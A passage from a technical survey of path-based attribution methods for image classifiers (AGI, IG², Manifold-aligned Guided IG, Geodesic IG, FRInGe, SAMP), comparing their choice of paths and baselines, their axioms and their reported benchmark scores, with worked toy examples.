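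Pan and colleagues also processed the maps of all methods before displaying them. They clipped the attributions to the range between the 80th and 99th percentiles, then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Four fifths of the pixels then share the lowest value, so the background looks dark and clean whatever the method found there. They describe this as a step for visualization and don't specify whether they computed the scores before or after it.

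One experiment changes only the path. It keeps the adversarial example as the baseline but replaces the curved path with a straight line, and the high attributions become more scattered. The evidence for this is only pictures, without scores. The straight line also brings back the distance factor, so a pixel whose value ends the search close to where it started gets almost no attribution, even if it moved up and down along the way. The pictures therefore can't separate the effect of a better route from the effect of removing the distance factor.

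In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) removed the clipping and gave every method 150 steps. They scored each method on 2,500 ImageNet images by subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score, so a higher result is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.371 | 0.504 | 0.253 |
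| IG, average-value baseline | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.339 |
| AGI | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.242 |

AGI now beats black-baseline IG on only one of three networks. In Pan and colleagues' results, the same difference roughly doubles on both of their networks. A straight line from an image filled with the input's average pixel value does better than AGI on all three networks, and it needs no search. Akhtar and Jalwana were promoting their own method and used different networks, so the clipping may not be the whole explanation. *Integrated Decision Gradients* reports a small advantage for AGI on ResNet-101, with an insertion score of 0.561 against 0.498 for IG and a deletion score of 0.172 against 0.181.

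### The koala and the tree trunk

AGI can show what separates the predicted class from one other class. For a photograph of a koala in a tree, the map against "toilet tissue" highlighted only the koala, while the map against "polecat" also highlighted part of the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps the network distinguish the koala from a polecat because polecats don't live in trees.

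The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. If it is right, covering the trunk should make "polecat" more likely relative to "koala" and affect "toilet tissue" much less. The method also collects the gradient of "koala" in both cases, and the rival class only determines where the path goes.

Pan and colleagues also ran two sanity checks on one example image. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, and they randomized the labels. A map should change in both cases, and the AGI map did. The map from guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only positive gradients back through the network, did not change enough when they randomized the labels. AGI therefore does more than detect edges, at least on this image. But any method built from the network's gradients is likely to produce a different map when the weights are random, so passing is only weak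 evidence for the choice of path.

### Other adversarial baselines

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) returns to the straight line, starting from the adversarial example nearest to the input. The method is called boundary-based integrated gradients because that adversarial example lies just across the boundary between two classes. For the linear example above, the shortest path to the boundary follows the gradient, so the attributions again have a ratio of 9 to 1.

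*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the path from transferable attacks, which produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this method by combining it with newer attacks, and reports scores 7.57% better on average. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) treats coarse and fine image detail separately and reports insertion scores 13.02% above AttEXplore's. But a feature that fools several networks may reveal more about what those networks have in common than about the one being explained.

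*ABE* (2025) considers AGI's search too narrow because it only targets chosen classes. However, *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) objects that adversarial searches already pass through many images unlike the training data, which makes the attributions less accurate. A wider search would probably make this problem worse.

For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines a perfect counterfactual baseline as the same scan with the disease removed and everything else unchanged. IG then gives attribution only to the diseased pixels, since all others match the baseline. By contrast, an adversarial example changes almost every pixel slightly and leaves the lesion in place.

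### Matching another image: IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, try to get a more meaningful counterfactual by moving the input towards a real image of another class. Their method, iterative gradient path integrated gradients (IG²), compares the two images by their activations in the network's second-to-last layer:

1. Choose a reference image from another class and record its activations.
2. Starting from the input, compute the gradient of the distance between the current activations and the reference's.
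3. Move the image a fixed distance η against this gradient, so that its activations become more like the reference's.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps (500 on ImageNet). The last image is the baseline, which they call GradCF, and the images along the way form the path, GradPath.
5. Integrate the gradient of the predicted class along this path, as in any path method.

IG² usually averages the attribution maps from about ten references. Unlike AGI, it keeps the sizes of the gradients, so sensitive pixels move further than others. It also doesn't force the baseline to stay close to the input. The reference is only a target and is never on the path.

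Zhuo and Ge present IG² as the first path method to use the gradient of a counterfactual class. AGI did this three years earlier, but Zhuo and Ge neither cite AGI nor include it in their experiments.

Zhuo and Ge also argue that GradCF is realistic, unlike an ordinary adversarial example. Their evidence is mostly pictures, such as handwritten digits that gain strokes in sensible places. However, nothing in the search favours realistic images. It changes pixels in whatever way brings the activations closer, and they acknowledge that the optimization follows the methods of adversarial attacks.

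### The path on small functions

We can check this path by hand using the output of a two-feature function in place of the activations. With (0, 0) as the reference, the search follows the steepest descent from (1, 1) until the output reaches 0. The table compares the attributions for very small steps with those of IG and Guided IG.

| Function | IG: x, y | Guided IG: x, y | IG²: x, y |
|---|---|---|---|
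| Ripple function | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| xy + 0.01x | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.01, 0 | 0.53, 0.48 |

IG² does well on both the ripple function and xy + 0.01x. On the ripple function, steepest descent soon settles into the same kind of channel as Guided IG does. On xy + 0.01x, both features decrease together because the search starts where both are present and the function is steep in each.

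If the input is on a plateau, where the main term is flat and only the ripple has a slope, a search that starts there gets stuck in the nearest trough of the ripple. This may be rare for real image classifiers, since adversarial attacks on them usually succeed.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit of the IG² path with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the input (3, 3) and the reference (0, 0). On the straight line, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG assigns x₂ zero attribution. The IG² path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, where the two arguments are equal. It then lowers both features until it reaches (0, 1), so x₂ also gets some attribution.

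This example breaks completeness, though. From (2, 3) onwards, small steps normally alternate between the features, and the function has a slope of 1 in each feature just before that feature moves. The attributions come to about 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, a total of 5, although the output fell by only 3. Smaller steps don't help, because the path runs along a kink where the function has no gradient. (If a step lands exactly on the kink and the software divides the gradient equally there, the attributions are 2 and 1, which is correct.) Lerma and Lucas found the same problem with max(x, y) and the straight line. Steepest descent makes it more likely because it tends to reach such kinks and then follow them.

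### Better baseline or better path?

Zhuo and Ge tested IG² on ImageNet with the Inception-v3 network. They measured localization and two versions of the softmax information curve (SIC), one that adds the top-ranked pixels and one that deletes them. In the table, Expected IG averages straight-line attribution maps whose baselines are real images from the same classes as the IG² references. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for blocks of pixels.

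| Method | Baseline | Localization AUC | SIC, adding (higher is better) | SIC, deleting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Black | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| Expected IG | Real images | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| KernelSHAP | Black | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.274 |
| IG² | GradCF | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

IG² has the best score in every column. Expected IG is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of reference images. IG² improves on it by 0.139 in localization and 0.099 in the adding version of SIC, but by almost nothing in the deleting version.

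IG² had a smaller advantage on other tasks. When classifying questions by the type of answer they require, it scored 0.942 on the test that adds words, and Expected IG scored 0.940. On synthetic data with five features, IG² had the best correlation with the features' approximate marginal contributions (0.610, against 0.596 for Expected IG and 0.349 for IG), but its infidelity score was worse than IG's (0.021 against 0.015).

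These comparisons change the baseline and the path together. Zhuo and Ge tested them separately on only one dataset, maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, where defect-free wafers are natural references.

| Path | Baseline | Localization AUC | SIC, adding | SIC, deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Real wafer maps | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
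| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| GradPath | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

On the straight line, replacing the black baseline with GradCF raised the localization score by 0.113, and switching to the curved path added only 0.004. For the adding version of SIC, the baseline contributed 0.013 and the path 0.056. So the path hardly improved agreement with the experts' markings, but it did improve the ranking as measured by the network's own behaviour. This is among the better evidence that a path can make attributions more faithful. However, it comes from a small network and one dataset, and GradCF and GradPath aren't independent, since the same search produces both.

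### Which reference, and which layer?

IG² replaces the choice of baseline with a choice of reference. Zhuo and Ge find that its attributions depend strongly on the reference's class but much less on which image of that class they use. A handwritten 5 gets different maps with a 3, a 6 or a 9 as the reference, as it should if the map explains the contrast between the two digits. Filling in the areas that IG² highlighted changed the network's prediction to the reference digit. Removing the upper right part of the 5, which Expected IG highlighted, did not change the prediction. These edits test the model directly, but on only one digit.

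On ImageNet, references from the network's top four predicted classes gave better results than references from random other classes when the photograph contained a distracting object, such as the person playing a saxophone. The localization score was 0.905 against 0.864, and the adding SIC was 0.901 against 0.876. On plain backgrounds, which made up about 72% of the images, random classes were better, with a localization score of 0.781 against 0.755 and an adding SIC of 0.568 against 0.537.

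Zhuo and Ge therefore suggest choosing the references to suit the photograph, although their main results use random ones. Choosing them this way is risky because someone who regards the player as a distraction would pick references that remove the player from the map, and might then miss that the network relies on the player to recognise a saxophone. The higher SIC suggests that such omissions weren't usual in their images, but it can't rule one out for a particular image.

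The step size has a similar effect. Small steps gave cleaner maps that missed parts of the object, and large steps gave more complete but noisier ones. Zhuo and Ge chose a moderate value for each dataset.

Zhuo and Ge examined the choice of layer only in pictures of wafer maps, where it made little difference to IG². In principle it can matter a lot. Suppose we multiply one activation in the second-to-last layer by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but that activation dominates the distance to the reference, so the path and the attributions change. IG² therefore lacks implementation invariance in the original sense. Zhuo and Ge prove a weaker version, which requires the two networks to have the same activations in the chosen layer as well as the same outputs.

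The search is also slow because it doubles the number of gradients to compute, and using ten references multiplies that number by ten. On the graphics card used in the tests, an ImageNet photograph took 108 seconds with IG², 37 with Guided IG and 8 with IG.

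## Paths near real data or shaped by the model

For a classifier trained on photographs, a path from a black image to a photograph passes through half-bright or half-revealed images outside the training data, so the gradients there may be a poor guide to how the classifier normally behaves. One group of methods therefore uses a generative model to keep the path close to realistic images. Another group derives the path from the classifier itself, as Guided IG does, but replaces Guided IG's greedy rule with a measure of distance.

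### Off the data manifold

Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers usually assume that these images lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. For example, if inputs have two features and all real data lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) goes through the centre, one unit away from any data. Training constrained the classifier only on the circle, so its slope at the centre could be almost anything.

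Lei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Denoising Diffusion Path* that the images along a path often drift away from the training distribution, which makes the noise worse, and that earlier work on alternative paths overlooked this problem.

Kim and colleagues apply the argument to Guided IG. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but Guided IG moves only some of them at a time. On the circle, a step of 0.1 from (0.71, 0.71) ends 0.005 away from the data if it follows the tangent, and 0.073 away if it changes only the first feature. Halving the step cuts the first distance to a quarter but the second only to about half. The path then needs twice as many steps, so smaller steps don't necessarily keep Guided IG near the data.

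### Metrics and geodesics

The quickest route across flat, even ground is a straight line, but if a swamp is in the way, it may bend around the swamp. A metric assigns a length to each small step, such as the time it takes in this example, and that length can depend on the step's location and direction. A geodesic is a path that no small change can make shorter. The methods below look for the shortest geodesic between the baseline and the input.

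The metric can come from a generative model such as a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code, the metric JᵀJ measures a small change in the code by how much it changes the image. For the circle, the code could be an angle θ, which the decoder turns into (cos θ, sin θ). The shortest path from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) then has length π, half the circumference. The straight line is shorter, but no code decodes to any point between its ends.

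The metric can also come from the classifier being explained, so that a step counts as longer where the classifier's output is steeper. The two metrics generally produce different paths.

### Paths from generative models

In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) integrate along geodesics under the VAE metric. They wanted cleaner maps and better protection against attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction, and they tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. Salek and Enguehard (2025) write in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* that the method requires training a VAE and retraining the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions. The map then explains the retrained classifier, which may differ from the original.

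Lei and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They build the path in pieces and keep its intermediate images near the training distribution. This path, too, depends on an auxiliary model.

Diffusion IG, which Kim, Lee and Choi (2026) introduced in *Diffusion Integrated Gradients*, trains a diffusion model on paths rather than images. The training paths come from a stick-breaking process, which splits a length of 1 into random pieces such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Users can then steer sampling towards paths with properties they want. This makes the method flexible, but a model of paths doesn't by itself keep the images realistic. The method's DiffID score, the insertion score minus the deletion score, was 0.637 on pets and 0.430 on 500 Mini-ImageNet photographs. According to the abstract, it matches or outperforms existing path methods,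 but the abstract doesn't give the margin.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, choose one flow for the whole dataset. The flow carries a reference distribution to the data distribution with the least kinetic action, which roughly means as little fast movement as possible. They prove that, under their axioms, the usual path integral is the only way to divide the output once the path is fixed, so choosing the path is a separate problem. In their experiments, a retraining step called Reflow made the maps more stable across random seeds, and deletion scores were competitive with those of other path methods.

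### Manifold-aligned Guided IG

Manifold-aligned Guided IG (MA-GIG) applies the rule of moving the least sensitive features first to a VAE's latent code instead of to pixels. Kim and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the input as latent codes z′ and z, and start at z′.
2. Decode the current code into an image and compute the classifier's gradient ∇F at that image.
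3. Convert it into a gradient for each latent number, g = Jᵀ∇F.
4. Select the 5% of latent numbers with the smallest absolute gradients, and move each of them a fraction η of its remaining distance towards its value in z.
5. Repeat until the path has 200 steps, with the last step going directly to the input. Use the real baseline and the real input as the two ends, because the VAE reproduces neither exactly.
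6. For each pixel, multiply the gradient at each image by the pixel's change up to the next image, and add up the products.

Changing one latent number changes many pixels together, in a way the decoder learned from real images. Real VAEs bring the path closer to the data manifold, whereas a perfect VAE would place every decoded image on it. On ImageNet, 57% of the images on MA-GIG paths had classifier features within the range of those of real images, compared with 40% for Guided IG.

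The last step can be large because the algorithm, as printed, selects from all latent numbers every time, including those that have almost reached their final values. A number with a persistently large gradient may therefore not move until the end. Even a number selected ten times has 35% of its distance left if η is 0.1. The final step covers all the remaining distance at once and adds any detail the decoder can't reproduce. Kim and colleagues observe that MA-GIG collects most of its attribution near the input. They explain this by the object being fully formed there, but the large final step may be part of the reason. On ResNet18, they found a completeness error 10% to 33% smaller than Guided IG's.

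They compared the methods using DiffID on three classifiers and three datasets, with a few hundred images per dataset. Higher scores are better. The table includes Enhanced IG, an older and simpler method that follows a straight line in the latent space of the same VAE.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, InceptionV1 | Pets, ResNet18 | Flowers, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
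| IG | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Straight latent line | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.194 | 0.360 | 0.170 |
| Manifold IG | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.349 | 0.167 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| MA-GIG | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 | 0.464 | 0.239 |

MA-GIG beat IG and Guided IG in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. On ImageNet, its lead over Guided IG was between 0.017 and 0.051. In a larger test with 5,000 images and ResNet18, MA-GIG scored 0.267, Guided IG 0.253 and IG 0.154, so Guided IG achieved most of the gain over IG without a VAE. MA-GIG's improvement was mainly in insertion. On deletion, it was better than Guided IG in five of the nine combinations and worse in four.

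The two latent paths that ignore the classifier did poorly. Manifold IG beat ordinary IG in only one of the nine combinations, and the straight latent line never did. But Kim and colleagues used only two optimization iterations to find Manifold IG's geodesic, so it might do better with a more thorough search.

The paper gives no running times in its main comparison, but MA-GIG clearly needs more computation per step than Guided IG, because each step also requires running the decoder and taking derivatives through it. As with Guided IG, the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

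### A realistic path can still collect noise

Keeping the path on the data manifold doesn't remove the off-path gradient. For the ripple function, suppose x and y are equal in all real data. The diagonal is then the data manifold, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on it. IG still gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5.

MA-GIG gives the same result with a perfect decoder that turns a single latent number t into (t, t). The latent gradient is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 everywhere, so the ripple doesn't affect the choice of path. But step 6 uses the pixel gradient, (1.5, −0.5), which still includes the ripple. Keeping only the part of the gradient along the manifold would give each pixel 1/2.

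The restriction helps with xy + 0.01x, where Guided IG gives x the entire attribution. On the diagonal, neither feature can change without the other, so the attributions are 0.51 for x and 0.50 for y. The lopsided split can return if the model's output depends on two latent numbers jointly. If one controls a cow and the other the grass, the guided rule may finish changing one before it starts changing the other.

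### Geodesic IG

Salek and Enguehard derive the metric from the classifier's gradient. They start with a toy dataset, half-moons, made up of two interleaved crescents of points in a plane. Their network's output barely changes except at the boundary between the crescents, so points well inside the same crescent get nearly the same output. IG still gives them quite different attributions, because some of the straight lines from the baseline run a long way along the steep boundary and others cross it quickly.

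For inputs with few features, Geodesic IG works as follows:

1. Collect points between the baseline and the input, either from the data or by generating them.
2. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 in the experiments.
3. Give each link a cost, its length times the average size of the gradient along it.
4. Find the cheapest chain of links from the baseline to the input with a standard route-finding method such as Dijkstra's algorithm.
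5. Integrate the gradient along this chain, multiplying it on each link by that link's own change in each feature.

For example, a direct link of length 1 with an average gradient of 4 costs 4. A detour over two links of length 0.8, with average gradients of 1 and 1.5, costs 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so the algorithm takes the detour. (The printed formula for the last step multiplies every link's gradient by the whole distance from the baseline to the input. For a linear model, it would count the total once for every link.)

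Images have too many pixels for any practical number of points to cover the space between a baseline and an input, so the method instead starts with points on the straight line and shifts them to reduce an energy. The energy is the sum, over all points, of each point's distance from its original position plus β times the size of the gradient at its new position. The printed formula has a minus sign before β, which would make large gradients lower the energy. Stochastic variational inference (SVI), an optimization method, learns a normal distribution for each shift, and the means of these distributions give the path. A small β leaves the path nearly straight, and a large β can push it far from the input and the baseline. Salek and Enguehard also had to add a penalty to keep the ends of the path from drifting.

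The next table shows the results of applying the ideal version of the link cost, with unlimited points, to the two small functions. The column for data-based paths assumes that all real data have x = y.

| Function | IG: x, y | Guided IG: x, y | Data-based path: x, y | Geodesic IG: x, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple function | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.51, 0.49 | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| xy + 0.01x | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.01, 0 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.50 |

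Geodesic IG does well on both the ripple example and xy + 0.01x. In the ripple example, its path follows the channel beside the diagonal where the ripple has no slope. For xy + 0.01x, the geodesic is almost a straight line, so the two features change together.

### The no-cancellation axiom

The theoretical case for Geodesic IG is weaker. Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom called no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute attributions to sum to the absolute change in output:

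Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

Their theorem is that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic under their metric. But for F = x − y between (0, 0) and (2, 1), every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3 while the output changes by 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The negative attribution is correct because increasing y lowers the output. The axiom therefore rules out attributions that show evidence both for and against a prediction.

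The theorem's metric also differs from the quantity the algorithm minimizes. The metric counts only the change in output along each step, so any path on which the output never reverses direction has the minimum length. The straight line through the ripple function is therefore a shortest path, although its absolute attributions sum to 2 instead of 1. The algorithm counts the whole gradient, including the part perpendicular to the path, which is why it avoids the ripple.

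### Half-moons and photographs

The half-moons experiments used a small network and 10,000 points at each of several noise levels, with five random seeds. Salek and Enguehard ranked the points by the sum of each point's absolute attributions and measured purity, the share of the top half that the network assigned to class 1. The score is the area under the curve of purity against noise, with a maximum of 0.6.

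The experiment on photographs used a ConvNeXt network and 100 images from Pascal VOC. It masked the highest-ranked pixels, from 1% to 65% of the image, and measured the drop in confidence and the resulting log-odds of the class. Higher is better in all three score columns.

| Method | Half-moons, purity | Photographs, drop in confidence | Photographs, log-odds | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
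| Random ranking | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 5 |
| Geodesic IG, nearest neighbours | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, energy | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 840 |

The purity score favours methods whose attributions don't cancel. By completeness, a point's signed attributions sum to nearly the same total on any path, but their absolute values do so only if positive and negative attributions don't cancel. The photographs are a more independent test, and the drop in confidence on them was 29% larger than for IG. The log-odds score was 15% higher than IG's and about 12% higher than that of the second-best method, gradient times input. Salek and Enguehard give no confidence intervals and tested only one network. They lacked the computing power to tune the settings, so the method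 may improve with tuning, but 100 photographs already took about 23 hours on one graphics card.

Martino and Tschiatschek later used Geodesic IG attributions to predict how small random changes to the image would affect the output. The mean squared error was between 3,810 and 6,290 on six networks, compared with less than 0.5 for IG. Attributions hundreds of times too large would produce errors of this size. Using the printed formula literally could be one cause, though the paper doesn't establish this.

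### Distances between predictions: FRInGe

FRInGe (Fisher–Rao integrated gradients) first chooses a route through the space of predictions, then searches for images whose predictions follow it. Martino and Tschiatschek take the square root of each class probability, which places every prediction on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest route between two predictions is then an arc of a great circle. For two classes, the route from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) has its midpoint at about (0.72, 0.28). With 1,000 classes, the route ends where every class has a probability of 0.001.

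The search starts at the real input and moves towards each point on the route in turn. Each step balances progress towards the next prediction against the size of the change, measured mainly by its effect on the classifier's predictions. Two further terms keep the image and its changes smooth. FRInGe then integrates the gradient of the predicted class's logit along the resulting path of images. The last image serves as the baseline, so users don't need to choose one.

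However, the search doesn't always reach equal probabilities, and completeness holds only for the image where the search stopped. Even measured against that image, the average completeness error was 1% on ResNet-18 but 42% on ResNet-50.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. The magnitude-aligned score (MAS) in the table resembles insertion but also penalises attributions whose running total doesn't rise in step with the classifier's confidence. FRInGe-B is a version that needs less computation and treats all classes except the predicted one as a single class.

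| Method | ResNet-18, insertion | ResNet-18, MAS | Inception-v3, insertion | Inception-v3, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.415 | 0.443 | 0.647 | 0.673 |
| Guided IG | 0.448 | 0.477 | 0.675 | 0.701 |
| Manifold IG | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.644 | 0.671 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.668 | 0.647 |
| Blur IG | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.758 | 0.735 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.709 | 0.761 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.723 | 0.743 |

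On all six networks, FRInGe's insertion score was 0.034 to 0.054 higher than Guided IG's and 0.053 to 0.100 higher than IG's. Blur IG scored higher still, possibly because the insertion test starts from a blurred image. FRInGe's settings were chosen using a subset of the same photographs, which may have slightly improved its results.

FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image on an H100 graphics card, depending on the network. IG with 300 steps took 2 to 15 seconds, so FRInGe was 4.7 to 22.3 times slower.

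### How much does the second model matter?

A data-based path makes the explanation depend on a second model as well as on the classifier. Kim and colleagues ran MA-GIG with four pretrained VAEs. On ImageNet with ResNet18, its DiffID score ranged from 0.236 to 0.271, and with two of the VAEs it was below Guided IG's 0.254. The choice of VAE could therefore matter more than the choice between Guided IG and MA-GIG. The VAE with the lowest reconstruction error gave the lowest score, so a user can't rely on picking the one that reproduces images best. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the VAE and call for ways to check whether a decoder suits the data.

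However, a generative model can change only how the attribution is split between pixels that interact, such as those of the cow and the grass. If the classifier's output were a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, every path would give the same attributions, because each pixel's attribution would be the whole change in its own function. A pixel that the classifier ignores gets zero on any path, so a generative model can't add grass to the explanation if the classifier doesn't use grass. In a deep network, most pixels interact, so the generative model can still change the attributions a lot.

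Kim and colleagues also tested whether their maps depend on the classifier's learned weights. They gradually randomized the weights and scored how consistently the maps changed. MA-GIG scored 0.625, Guided IG 0.308, IG 0.073 and Manifold IG −0.003. This is good evidence that MA-GIG's maps don't merely reflect what the decoder learned about how pets or flowers look, though it doesn't show that the maps are correct.

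Salek and Enguehard raise a different concern, that keeping the path near plausible images may hide a classifier's biases. They argue that a metric based on the classifier makes such biases easier to see, but they don't test this. Kim and colleagues provide a counterexample from the flower dataset, where photographs of some classes often have watermarks. MA-GIG highlighted these, so a data-based path can reveal a shortcut. A mark that the VAE can't reproduce would be a harder case, because it would appear only in the final step, when the real photograph replaces the decoded one.

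### Does a path around steep places miss the decision?

The main objection to a model-based metric is that the classifier may make its decision in the steep regions. Integrated Decision Gradients gives these regions more weight for that reason. Salek and Enguehard reply that their path still crosses them, but as quickly as possible.

This is a good answer for the nearest-neighbour version. If the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, the gradient's magnitude is 100, and multiplying it by the distance gives 100 × 0.01 = 1. A gentle rise over a distance of 1 gives the same product, 1 × 1 = 1. Minimising this product therefore doesn't steer the path away from a steep boundary, provided the path crosses in the direction of the gradient. Crossing at 60° to the gradient would double both the distance and the product. Completeness also guarantees that the whole change in output appears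 in the attributions, wherever the path crosses.

The answer doesn't apply to the energy version, which Salek and Enguehard used for photographs. Its energy penalises the gradient at each point but not between points. If the output rises from 0 to 1 between positions 0.50 and 0.51, moving the nearest points to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the energy. The path then steps over the boundary, and a sum that uses only the gradients at those points misses the entire change. They acknowledge that this version is a heuristic and not a true geodesic, and they point to its better scores as evidence that it captures the main benefit. A completeness check for each image would show whether the sum had missed the change in output.

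FRInGe avoids this problem in principle, because it spaces its targets by how much the prediction changes. But its ablation study raises doubts about how much the metric contributes. Without the two smoothness terms, the Fisher–Rao version scored slightly below a version with ordinary gradient steps on all six networks. On ResNet-18, the insertion scores were 0.347 for the Fisher–Rao version, 0.358 for ordinary steps and 0.492 for the full method. Martino and Tschiatschek didn't test ordinary steps with smoothing on the full set of photographs, so the metric may still help when combined with smoothing. FRInGe needs no second model, but much of its advantage seems to depend on smoothness, an assumption about images that doesn't come from the classifier.

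## Rules that concentrate credit

Guided IG moves the least sensitive pixels first, while the salient manipulation path (SAMP) moves the most influential pixels first. Both have better reported scores than IG. IDGI and integrated decision gradients can keep the straight line and change only how much each gradient counts. SIGMA moves through the image space at random and rescales the gradients along the way. If the path mattered most, these last three methods should do worse than methods that choose the path carefully.

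### The most influential pixels first

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, choose between paths by how strongly they concentrate the attributions. Their Concentration Principle prefers the path with the largest variance,

Var(a) = (1/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²,

where d is the number of pixels and ā is the average attribution. Completeness fixes the average, so the variance is large when a few pixels take most of the total. For three features with a total of 1, attributions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have a variance of 0.069 and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) a variance of 0.002, so the principle prefers the former.

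Zhang and colleagues defend this preference for concentrated credit because it makes the attribution map clearer, sparser and better looking, but these qualities are little evidence of how the model works. The preference does no harm when pixels don't interact, as in a model that counts blue pixels, because every path then gives the same attributions. If the classifier needs two pixels together, the principle favours giving one of them all the credit.

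To make the search manageable, SAMP considers only paths that switch pixels in small groups from their starting values to their final values. Even ten pixels, switched one at a time, allow 3.6 million orders, so the algorithm is greedy:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. For each pixel that has not yet switched, multiply its gradient by the distance it has to travel. The product estimates how much the switch would raise the output.
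3. Switch the pixels with the largest products, and add each product to that pixel's attribution.
4. Repeat from the new image until it equals the input.

SAMP also runs a path from the input back to a baseline, removing the most influential pixels first, and combines the two maps. An extended version, SAMP++, limits how far the image can move in one step, so the sum stays closer to the integral. It also replaces the gradient with a running average of current and earlier gradients to help the search cross flat regions.

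The argument for the greedy rule treats the attributions collected along the path as a random walk. With very many pixels, the steps are assumed to be nearly independent, so the algorithm can maximise them one by one. Near-independence is doubtful in a neural network, because switching one pixel changes the gradients of others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how close the greedy path comes to the best one.

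The two small functions used earlier show what the rule does. The table gives the path from the baseline to the input, without the running average.

| Function | IG: x, y | Guided IG: x, y | SAMP, whole switches: x, y | SAMP, tiny steps: x, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + 0.01x | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.01, 0 | 0.01, 1.00 | 0.505, 0.505 |
| Ripple function | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.51, 0.49 | 1.50, −0.36 | 0.53, 0.47 |

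For xy + 0.01x, SAMP switches x first because only x has a slope at the start, and y then gets almost all the credit. Guided IG switches y first and gives all the credit to x. This result is slightly more concentrated, so even with two features, SAMP's greedy rule fails to reach the concentration it is meant to maximize. SAMP's return path, from (1, 1) to (0, 0), gives (1.01, 0), and averaging the two directions gives the same nearly even split as IG.

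On the ripple function, SAMP does badly when it switches a whole feature in one step, because it uses the gradient at the start of the switch for the whole distance. The attributions then sum to 1.14 instead of 1. With tiny steps, x gets about 0.0157 ahead of y, and the path then follows a channel beside the diagonal where the ripple has almost no slope. Guided IG follows the matching channel on the other side, with y ahead. Opposite rules can remove the same noise because both move the path off the diagonal, where the ripple is steep.

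### Why both orders can score well

Zhang and colleagues tested SAMP on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network. They divided each logit by the full photograph's logit, so an insertion score above 1 means that partly revealed images often got higher logits than the complete one. The last five rows come from tests without the running average.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
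|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.197 | 0.725 |
| Blur IG | 0.261 | 0.712 |
| Guided IG | 0.167 | 0.699 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.897 |
| SAMP | 0.154 | 0.984 |
| SAMP++ | 0.145 | 1.116 |
| Towards the baseline only | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Towards the input only | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both, steps of at most 1/10 of the distance | 0.159 | 1.056 |
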